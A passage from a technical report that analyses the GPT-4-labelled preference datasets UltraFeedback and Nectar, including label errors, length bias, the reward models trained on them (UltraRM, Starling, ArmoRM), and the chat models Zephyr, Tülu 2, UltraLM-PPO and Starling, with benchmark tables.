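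| Scorer | Agreement with the labels | Connection to UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70–80% | Trained on it |
| ArmoRM, general score | 74.6% | Built on FsfairX |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 73.0% | Said to be trained without it, but see below |
| ArmoRM, safety rating | 45.2% | Safety part trained on other data, within the same model |

*Helpful or Safe?* says that Skywork-Reward-V2 was "trained without UF" (UltraFeedback), but this is doubtful. Liu and colleagues, who built the model, write that the first stage of their work drew on Preference 700K, the same mix that FsfairX was trained on. UltraFeedback is the largest part of that mix. In the first stage, however, other language models relabeled the selected pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. A later stage kept an old label without a new check only if a reward model predicted with high confidence that it was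 right.

Skywork-Reward-V2 may therefore have seen many of UltraFeedback's responses while learning rather little from GPT-4's ratings of them, which makes it the most independent of the four. It also seems to be a better judge than FsfairX, since an eight-billion-parameter version built on Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 70.6% on the Chatbot Arena preferences. Yet it agreed with UltraFeedback's labels about as often as ArmoRM did. The gap was 1.6 points, or eight pairs out of 500, well within the margin of error of about four points. So the figure of roughly 75% probably doesn't depend much on whether the scorer learned from GPT-4's ratings.

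### Helpfulness against safety

*Helpful or Safe?* bases its main argument on the fourth row of the table. A universal measure of quality should hold up under any reasonable scorer. UltraFeedback's labels held up fairly well under two general scorers but failed under a safety scorer, so the study concludes that they are consistent with one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. It connects this to a broader argument by Sorensen and colleagues that RLHF reduces conflicting values to a single number.

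This is plausible because GPT-4 rated the responses for helpfulness, not safety. But the 45.2% is weaker support than it looks, because most of UltraFeedback's prompts have nothing to do with safety. When Djuhera and colleagues had a language model label the samples in their five datasets, it rated 95 to 98% of them as safe. At that rate, a random sample of 500 pairs would contain only 10 to 25 with a safety problem. In the others, a safety scorer has to choose between, say, two explanations of photosynthesis. Its preference should have little to do with which is better, so agreement near 50% is expected.

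The safety scorer agreed with slightly under 50% of the labels: 226, or 24 fewer than guessing would give on average. The reported p-value is 0.033, meaning a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 30 such samples. If the gap isn't due to chance, GPT-4 may have rated responses higher when they were helpful but less safe. Or the safety scorer may give higher scores to short, cautious answers in general, even on harmless topics, while GPT-4 rates full answers higher.

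A better test would use only prompts where a full answer could cause harm, and count how often the label rates the compliant response higher. A random sample contains too few such prompts to measure this.

### A correct answer in third place

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each UltraFeedback prompt. They scored the four responses to each prompt by how close they were in meaning to the reference, then looked for prompts where these scores matched UltraFeedback's ratings poorly. For some prompts, facts can settle whether the scores or the ratings are wrong.

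One such prompt is a question about who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*, with an instruction to keep the answer short and not put it in a sentence. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

| Response | UltraFeedback score | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cher, then an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| LaVern Baker | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Mr. Featherstone, then more unrelated questions and answers | 3.00 | 0.08 |
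| Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%) | 2.50 | 0.11 |

The second response is correct and follows the instructions, but GPT-4 scored it below two wrong and rambling ones. A pair based on these scores would have "Cher" as the chosen response. The confidence percentage in the last response probably comes from the calibration principle.

It's hard to tell how common such errors are, because the study's measure of fit is a crude way to find them. It uses the cosine similarity between the two sets of four scores, which isn't very sensitive to how the responses are ranked. For this prompt the similarity is 0.67. If GPT-4 had swapped the scores of the first two responses, putting the correct answer first, the similarity would have risen only to 0.73. A low value often just means that one response is much closer to the reference than the others. The method also works better for trivia than for poems,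 where a good response needn't resemble GPT-4o's.

Lee and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on the 1% of prompts with the worst fit, about 640. They trained one version on UltraFeedback's labels and another on labels based on similarity to the reference. With DPO, the new labels raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8%. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, they lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1%. On a second benchmark, Evol-Instruct, the new labels did better by about a point or less with both methods. The MT-Bench results contradict Lee and colleagues' claim that the new labels did consistently better. Differences of this size could also easily be noise, since win rates in another of their experiments had a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points across repeated runs of the same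 training.

### Length and style

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers that are no better than shorter ones. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favor certain lengths and styles.

None of the checks above shows how much of the length gap between UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses is due to bias. A statistical comparison could show this if it held quality constant using a measure other than GPT-4's ratings.

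Agreement between GPT-4 and reward models can't rule out a shared bias. Liu and colleagues also report results on RM-Bench, a test built from response pairs in which a small change makes one response wrong. In the hardest pairs, the wrong response has the more attractive style. Across the whole test, FsfairX was correct 70.5% of the time and ArmoRM 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 mentioned above reached 82.6%. If GPT-4 chose a response for its length or formatting, FsfairX or ArmoRM could well prefer the same response for the same reason.

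Another possible bias is a judge's preference for its own writing. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* treats this as a minor concern for AI feedback, because the responses in a comparison usually come from the same model. That reasoning doesn't apply to UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 models, including GPT-4 itself.

### Relabeling, and the lack of a similar check for Nectar

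Newer models could judge the responses again, and some studies have relabeled them for practical reasons. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* relabeled UltraFeedback's pairs with PairRM, which also judged the study's newly sampled responses, to make a comparison fair. PairRM is much smaller than GPT-4, so its labels aren't obviously better.

In the largest effort, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained on a curated 26 million. Their human annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. Adding back some discarded pairs with new labels also improved results, but the researchers didn't have the budget to verify those labels. They caution that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. Curation by models alone, without human labels to guide it, was unsatisfactory, though they could not afford to use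 the strongest reasoning models of 2025. Their figures cover the whole collection, so they don't show how many of UltraFeedback's labels changed.

Nectar has had much less scrutiny, and comparable checks of its rankings against people or other models are hard to find. In Devine's experiment with Mitsu, which tested a similar procedure on different data, few rankings stayed the same when GPT-4 repeated them. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) examined the models trained on Nectar for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Starling's chat model was sycophantic in its feedback on poems, but only slightly more so than OpenChat-3.5, an earlier open model used for comparison.

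The study suggests that Nectar's labels might encourage flattery less because there was no human rater to flatter, but it notes that GPT-4, which produced the labels, had also shown sycophantic tendencies. It also suggests that Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn the preference. Testing the trained models can't show which explanation is right. Comparing GPT-4's rankings of flattering and frank responses in Nectar would be more direct.

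## Reward models trained on the corpora

UltraFeedback and Nectar were first used to train reward models. Testing these models on new prompts shows which preferences they learned from the labels. The UltraFeedback team released UltraRM, and the Nectar team released two Starling reward models. A third group trained ArmoRM on UltraFeedback's ratings and other data.

### UltraRM and its margin

Cui and colleagues built UltraRM on LLaMA2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and took the loss from Meta's own reward models:

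loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m is the gap between the two responses' recorded scores, normalized so that it never exceeds 1. For datasets that only record which response won, m is 0 and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

If two responses have average aspect ratings of 4.5 and 3.0, and the normalization divides by the largest possible gap, 4 points, then m is 0.375. When the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher, the loss is −log σ(0.625), or 0.43, against 0.31 without the margin. The gradient that pushes the two rewards apart is also about 30% larger. For ratings of 4.5 and 4.25, m is only 0.06 and the loss is 0.33. The margin therefore gives slightly more weight to pairs with a large rating gap than to pairs with a small one.

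UltraRM's margin may not have mattered for accuracy either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared loss functions on about 7,000 human preferences, which annotators had graded as slight, clear or strong. Models trained with the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a strong one counts as if it appeared three times, raised the score to 92.7. The margins in this comparison were 1, 2 and 3, much larger than UltraRM's, so the result may not carry over exactly.

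Cui and colleagues tested UltraRM on four datasets of human preferences. One of them, Stanford's SHP, is based on votes in online communities. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred.

| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI Summarization | SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, UltraFeedback only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
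| UltraRM, with three human-labeled sets | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Ziya (7B) | 61.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 67.6 | – | 71.8 | 53.9 | – |
| Meta's Llama 2 reward model (70B, unreleased) | 72.0 | – | 75.5 | 80.0 | – |

Ziya was the best of the earlier open models with results on all four sets. The last two models had been trained on WebGPT, so Cui and colleagues left out their scores on that set.

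A reward model trained only on GPT-4's ratings predicted human choices correctly about two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence that training on UltraFeedback's labels generalizes to human preferences. The lead over Ziya is harder to interpret, because UltraRM's base model is newer and nearly twice as large. Cui and colleagues write that the UltraFeedback-only version surpasses all the other baselines, but OpenAssistant's model did better on two of the three test sets for which it has a score.

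Adding other datasets to UltraFeedback raised the reward model's average accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. This gain is weak evidence about UltraFeedback itself, because the added datasets share their sources with three of the four tests. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on those three tests and by only 0.1 points on the fourth, WebGPT.

Cui and colleagues also used UltraRM for best-of-n sampling. Their chat model UltraLM-13B generated 16 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction, and UltraRM picked the best of the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The win rate against text-davinci-003 was 76.5% with a single response, 84.6% with two and 91.5% with 16. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the test mainly shows that UltraRM had learned to predict GPT-4's preferences. Some of the gain also comes from a low baseline. The team sampled at a temperature of 1, which makes responses more varied and sometimes worse, and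 the single-response win rate was below UltraLM's official AlpacaEval score of 80.7%.

UltraCM, a separate model trained on GPT-4's written critiques, produces feedback instead of a numerical score. GPT-4 also graded this feedback, giving it an average of 5.92 out of 7, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo (6.17) and ahead of the best other open critic (5.41).

### The Starling reward models

Zhu and colleagues trained Starling-RM-7B-alpha and later Starling-RM-34B on Nectar, using the likelihood of the full seven-way ranking. The larger model starts from Yi-34B-Chat, made by the Chinese company 01.AI. The researchers published three tests of their own, each with up to 1,000 prompts.

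| Test | Starling-RM-7B (%) | Starling-RM-34B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| True answers above false ones, TruthfulQA | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| Safe responses above unsafe ones | 76.7 | 78.2 |

Both models did worst in the middle row, even though that test is contaminated by the TruthfulQA questions in Nectar. A GPT-4 ranking reflects accuracy, detail and writing quality together, and a reward model may learn to recognize detail and good writing more easily than accuracy.

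### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings and then combines them. The design aims to keep the detail lost when ratings are converted to pairs, and to show why the model scores one response above another.

They started from FsfairX, a reward model by Dong and colleagues trained partly on UltraFeedback, and froze everything except a new final layer, which predicts 19 ratings by linear regression. The ratings come from eight datasets. UltraFeedback is the largest, with 240,000 examples, and supplies five of the ratings, one for each of its four aspects and one overall score. The other datasets include HelpSteer and some that cover safety and code. No response has all 19 ratings, so the regression skips the missing ones. HelpSteer and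 UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, but the team kept the two as separate outputs because humans rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

A second, small network takes only the prompt as input and sets how much each rating counts. Its weights are never negative and add up to 1. In an example with just two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, response A has 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B has 0.5 and 0.9. For a harmless question, the network might weight helpfulness at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, so A scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.58. For a dangerous request, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, so B scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.41. The network was trained to set the weights on ten sets of preference pairs, with UltraFeedback again the largest.

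Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 ratings rose strongly with verbosity. A weighted average would inherit that, so they subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity

They chose λ for each rating so that its correlation with verbosity, measured on UltraFeedback, became zero. This removes a preference for padding, but it also removes any legitimate advantage of longer answers. If fuller answers serve people with hard questions better, the correlation should be above zero.

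### RewardBench in 2024

RewardBench compares these models on the same test. The following scores are from the June 2024 version of the paper by Lambert and colleagues. They include GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, which picks the better response directly, without further training.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older human sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
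| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Starling 34B | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Starling 7B | 71.4 | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 68.2 | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 |

ArmoRM had the highest score in the whole table at the time, 5.4 points above FsfairX, the model it was built on. Most of the gain was in hard chat and reasoning. Some of the reasoning gain may come from training on similar data. Half of that category's score comes from math problems in PRM800K, a set of solutions that people had checked step by step, and the network that sets ArmoRM's weights was trained on 80,000 pairs from the same project.

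Every model in the table gets nearly all the easy chat pairs right, so the models differ mainly on the other pairs. Chat Hard includes pairs designed to fool AI judges, in which the worse response reads well but answers a slightly different question.

| Type of pair in Chat Hard | UltraRM | Starling 7B | Starling 34B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decent MT-Bench answers, one better | 86.5 | 78.4 | 91.9 | 86.5 |
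| Ordinary pairs | 85.0 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Worse response answers a similar prompt | 48.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 67.9 |
| Worse response answers a similar prompt by GPT-4 | 43.5 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 77.2 |
| Worse response is an unhelpful one by GPT-4 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| Traps made by hand | 43.5 | 28.3 | 47.8 | 69.6 |

(The breakdown implies 58.6 for UltraRM on Chat Hard as a whole, slightly above the 55.5 in the main results.)

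The 34-billion-parameter Starling performs extremely well on ordinary pairs. But when the worse response answers a similar prompt instead of the one given, the model prefers it more than two times in three, which is worse than chance. The model has evidently learned to recognize a good answer but gives too little weight to whether it addresses what the user asked.

The way the corpora pair responses is a more likely cause than GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 74.3 on Chat Hard and so judges most of these pairs correctly. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, all the responses being compared were written for the same prompt, so fluent answers to the wrong question are rare. A reward model can therefore fit nearly all its training pairs while making little use of the prompt.

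The safety scores are more direct evidence of the data's influence. UltraRM scored a refusal higher than a harmful answer for only 18% of dangerous requests and 21% of offensive ones. When a request only sounded dangerous, it correctly scored the helpful answer higher 94.8% of the time. This is what one would expect from training on UltraFeedback, whose builders added no safety prompts and whose four rated aspects don't include harm. The human-labeled conversations in UltraRM's training mix came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Nectar also drew on the harmlessness part, and both Starling models scored above 85 on safety. The base models also differ, so the data may not explain the whole difference in scores.

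Lambert and colleagues also tested models trained with DPO, scoring responses by the implicit reward. Two of these, the alpha and beta versions of Zephyr, allow a closer comparison because, according to Lambert and colleagues, they differ only in how the H4 team filtered UltraFeedback. They attribute alpha's higher safety score, 74.3 against 61.0, to the removal of refusals from the data. Beta scored higher on easy chat, 95.3 to 91.6.

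Scores on the same tests also depend heavily on the starting model. OLMo-7B-Instruct and the smallest Tülu 2 model, which also finished their training with DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 66.7 and 71.7 overall. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 76.1. RewardBench scores are therefore a poor way to compare corpora unless the base model is the same.

### Newer tests

These models have since fallen well behind. By October 2024, the *HelpSteer2-Preference* team had the best RewardBench score, 94.1. In 2025, Malik and colleagues listed the leading models on RewardBench 2, which scored between 72.5 and 84.1. The list did not include UltraRM, the Starling models or ArmoRM. The top model was the eight-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which is about the size of ArmoRM, so better data and a better base model explain more of the progress than size does.

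Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base models on two collections of preference data: the Tülu 3 mix, with 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork's selection of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, the total scores on RewardBench 2 were close, at 69.4 for Tülu 3 and 70.5 for Skywork. But the model trained on GPT-4o labels scored much higher on factuality (75.4 against 62.5) and much lower on focus (76.2 against 92.3), which tests whether a reward model marks down answers that drift off the topic. Training on both collections raised the total to 72.8. UltraRM and Starling, trained two years earlier on labels from a weaker judge, had a similar weakness in Chat Hard.

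A reward model that ranks low can still be useful. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. PPO results depended far less on the score. When the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, any RewardBench 2 score from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result. The correlation may even be negative at the top of the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best models of its time, those with higher RewardBench scores led to worse results after reinforcement learning.

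Researchers still use ArmoRM because its structure is unusual and its weights are public. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses it as one of two test cases. The library computes the reward after each layer, as if the model stopped there, and records the layer at which the reward gap between two responses reaches half its final size. In an older Skywork model, this point came about 90% of the way through the network for every kind of preference. In ArmoRM it came earlier and varied much more from pair to pair, which *reward-lens* attributes to the model's separate ratings.

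In the same experiments, ArmoRM's rewards for the two responses differed by 0.02 to 0.10, and Skywork's by 4 to 10. In PPO, a drift penalty that suits Skywork would therefore leave ArmoRM's rewards with almost no effect.

### Models trained on human labels

The strongest open alternative to GPT-4's labels in 2024 was NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2*, for which Wang, Dong and colleagues collected human ratings of two responses to each of only 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated every response on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped responses on which the raters still differed widely, discarding about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data.

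The HelpSteer2 paper trained Llama 3 70B separately on HelpSteer2 and on three older human-labeled sets. Two of these are HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. The overall RewardBench score in this comparison excludes the older human-labeled sets that are part of the benchmark.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
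|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

By the same count, ArmoRM scored 90.8 and Starling-RM-34B scored 82.7. The models trained on GPT-4's judgments therefore scored within the range of those trained on human labels or slightly above it. The 23-point difference between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer, both rated by people, is larger than any difference between human and GPT-4 labels apparent in the table.

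HelpSteer2's lead may come from more raters, stricter filtering, and better responses written by newer models. The team also combined the five predicted ratings using weights that they searched for, apparently on RewardBench itself. Using the helpfulness rating alone lowered a larger model's score by one point, so the search explains little of the lead. The comparison lacks the most important result for this report, because nobody in it trained Llama 3 70B on UltraFeedback or Nectar.

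Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared UltraFeedback directly with human-labeled data. They trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on four datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was best for ordinary chat at every size they tested, HH-RLHF was best for reasoning, and a safety dataset was best for safety. Adding more data from the same dataset seldom helped. According to the summary of their results in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored below 55% on Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50%, whether it was trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF.

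Because both models score near chance on Chat Hard, their results don't show whether the AI or human labels were better. Both corpora may have lacked something that Chat Hard requires, such as pairs with an off-topic answer, or the base model may have been too weak to use what was there. FsfairX, with a newer base and UltraFeedback as 43% of its data, reached 65.1. A stronger base did not help with HH-RLHF, since Llama 3 70B trained on it scored only 54.6. Even a clear gap would have had other possible explanations, because the two corpora contain different prompts and responses, and Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in HH-RLHF. Isolating the effect of the labels would require people and GPT-4 to label the same pairs, and the same model to be trained on each set of labels.

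*HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the poor result to noisy labels, but experiments by Shen and colleagues make that doubtful. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of the training pairs. Models trained on the altered UltraFeedback still reached 93 to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and the pattern was the same on RewardBench. Models trained on the altered HH-RLHF reached 79 to 93%.

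To see why, suppose the labels favor response A over a similar response B 90% of the time. After random swaps in 30% of pairs, they still favor A 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, so the reward model becomes less sure but still ranks A first. Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence, with predicted probabilities drifting toward 0.5.

This is reassuring about UltraFeedback's false 10s, which reversed about 3% of the pairs under Zephyr's rule. But those errors always favored the worst responses instead of occurring at random. If those responses share a trait, such as being empty or evasive, a reward model can learn to score it highly.

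### Biases and where they come from

Length is the bias people most often suspect in models trained on GPT-4's labels. ArmoRM's team found it in most of the ratings their model predicted, and Starling's developers warn of it. But human labels can produce it too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct one of about the same length, and a padded correct one of nearly 480 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

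One of the five was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, trained on WebGPT's human choices and other data. It did no better than chance with the normal answers and much better with the padded ones, so it was rewarding length more than correctness. Several newer models, whose developers had worked to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. ArmoRM's correction for length carries the same risk, but Fein and colleagues did not test ArmoRM, UltraRM or Starling.

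All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. They scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and when the correct answer came with such a phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. UltraFeedback might counter this, because GPT-4 rated honesty separately and gave credit for well-placed uncertainty. However, honesty makes up only a quarter of the average rating, and it is unknown whether UltraRM learned to reward such uncertainty.

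Fein and colleagues also found sycophancy and a tendency to favor or penalize text that resembles the style of particular language models. UltraFeedback's builders tried to reduce the second risk with their varied pool of models.

Some of these faults are easy to repair after training. To reduce length bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, then removed the direction of the difference from the activations before the model computed its reward. The method worked for biases involving length, expressions of doubt and the order of answers, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy or style, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

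The evidence that a bias came from the corpus is strongest for safety, where UltraRM's preference for compliance matches a known gap in the data, and filtering out refusals coincided with a similar shift in Zephyr. The evidence is weaker for length. UltraFeedback's preferred responses are a third longer than the rejected ones, but a model trained on human choices also favored longer responses, and no one has trained the same base model on UltraFeedback with only the length gap removed.

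## Chat models trained on the corpora

Most developers who downloaded UltraFeedback or Nectar wanted a better chatbot, and four releases from late 2023 show the results. Each team started with an existing chat model, or fine-tuned a model for chat, and then trained it on GPT-4's preferences.

| Model | Starting point | Source of preferences | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | UltraFeedback pairs | DPO |
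| Tülu 2+DPO (7B, 13B, 70B) | Llama 2, fine-tuned on a mix of instruction datasets | UltraFeedback pairs | DPO |
| UltraLM-13B-PPO | LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | UltraRM, on UltraFeedback's prompts | PPO |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral 7B | Starling-RM-7B-alpha, trained on Nectar | APA, an alternative to PPO |

### Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on all of them produced a chatbot that capitalized words incorrectly and told people it had no personal experiences when they asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1 and an unusually low learning rate. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

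The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 70B Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model scored slightly higher, with 92.66% against 90.60%.

To find out which steps mattered, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each step.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
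|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| UltraChat, then fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Training with DPO alone failed badly. The model could answer a question but then kept printing the markers that separate conversation turns. A likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair use the same chat format, so comparing them teaches the model nothing about that format.

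The third row is the most informative about GPT-4's labels. Tunstall and colleagues write that the extra fine-tuning made no impact, but the scores fell by 0.45 and by seven points. The model got worse when it was trained to imitate the responses GPT-4 rated highest, even though it improved when it was trained to prefer them over other responses. A top-rated response is only the best of four, so it can be a poor example to copy and still be the right choice in its pair.

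Tunstall and colleagues also describe the last row as a large increase on both benchmarks. The increase is large on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval it is 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Nearly all of the AlpacaEval score after one pass of DPO therefore still came from UltraChat. The released model was trained on UltraFeedback for three passes, and its rise to 90.60% must have come mostly from the later passes.

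After one pass of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign that it has begun to memorize them and that training should stop. Tunstall and colleagues call this strong overfitting, and were surprised that it did not lower the model's scores on either chat benchmark. They got the best results with one pass over UltraChat and three of DPO. If the model had trained on UltraChat for more than one pass, longer DPO training made it worse.

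One possible explanation is that extra passes keep strengthening the general habits that GPT-4 rewarded, even after the model has nothing left to learn about individual pairs. Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, is more skeptical. The MT-Bench scores for different numbers of passes all lie between about 7.0 and 7.3, and he notes in his Interconnects post that people often treat variations of this size as noise. The AlpacaEval gain of 4.5 points between one pass and three is nearly three standard errors, so it is harder to dismiss.

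### Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute fine-tuned Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples, a mix of human-written and model-written data. They then trained the models with DPO, using Zephyr's settings. DPO on the largest model took about seven days on a 512-core Google TPU system. To the team's knowledge, it was the largest DPO-trained model released at that point. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

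| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (math) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
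| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points at every model size. According to Lambert, the first pass in the 70B run added five points, the second another four, and the third very little. The MT-Bench results only partly match, since the smallest model gained nothing there, although GPT-4 judges both tests. One possible reason is that MT-Bench tests follow-up questions, math and coding, where UltraFeedback has gaps.

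TydiQA is the only test where the score dropped seriously. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the mostly English training data and expect that adding other languages would help. The scoring may also contribute, because it measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to write fuller answers loses points even when it is right. The TydiQA drop lowered the 70B model's average over seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1, even though its AlpacaEval score rose.

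The institute kept working with UltraFeedback afterwards, and *Tulu 3* (2024) used the corpus to compare variants of DPO.

### UltraLM-13B-PPO

Cui and colleagues used a reward model instead. In each of 80 rounds of PPO, UltraLM-13B generated 512 responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and UltraRM scored them. UltraLM-13B was thus trained on about 41,000 of its own responses, whereas Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on other models' responses. GPT-4 then judged the trained model's responses to three sets of prompts.

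| Prompts | Opponent | Before PPO: win / tie / loss (%) | After PPO: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | 80.7 wins | 86.3 wins |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 / 14.7 / 45.4 | 57.8 / 10.1 / 32.1 |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.2 / 34.8 / 27.0 | 64.9 / 15.6 / 19.5 |

The average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, the 16.8-point gain that Cui and colleagues highlight. Some of that gain came from ties that became wins. On UltraChat, wins rose by almost 27 points but losses fell by only 7.5. Counting each tie on the last two sets as half a win gives an average gain of about 13 points, which is still large.

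Two of the three tests also closely resemble the training data, because Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supplied many of UltraFeedback's prompts. The model gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval, the test with the least overlap, but it already won most of its comparisons there, so it had less room to improve.

PPO did not capture all the improvement that UltraRM could provide. On AlpacaEval, single responses from the PPO model scored five points lower than the original UltraLM with best-of-16 sampling, although that sampling method needs much more compute.

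The average score on nine benchmarks of reading, knowledge and common sense rose from 63.3 to 64.3. The largest gain after HellaSwag's was 2.7 points on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall. The score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, fell by 1.5 points.

### Starling

Zhu and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, which already scored above Zephyr on MT-Bench, and improved it further by training it against Starling's reward model.

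| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.81 | 88.51 | 64.3 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 8.09 | 91.99 | 63.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.37 | 70 |
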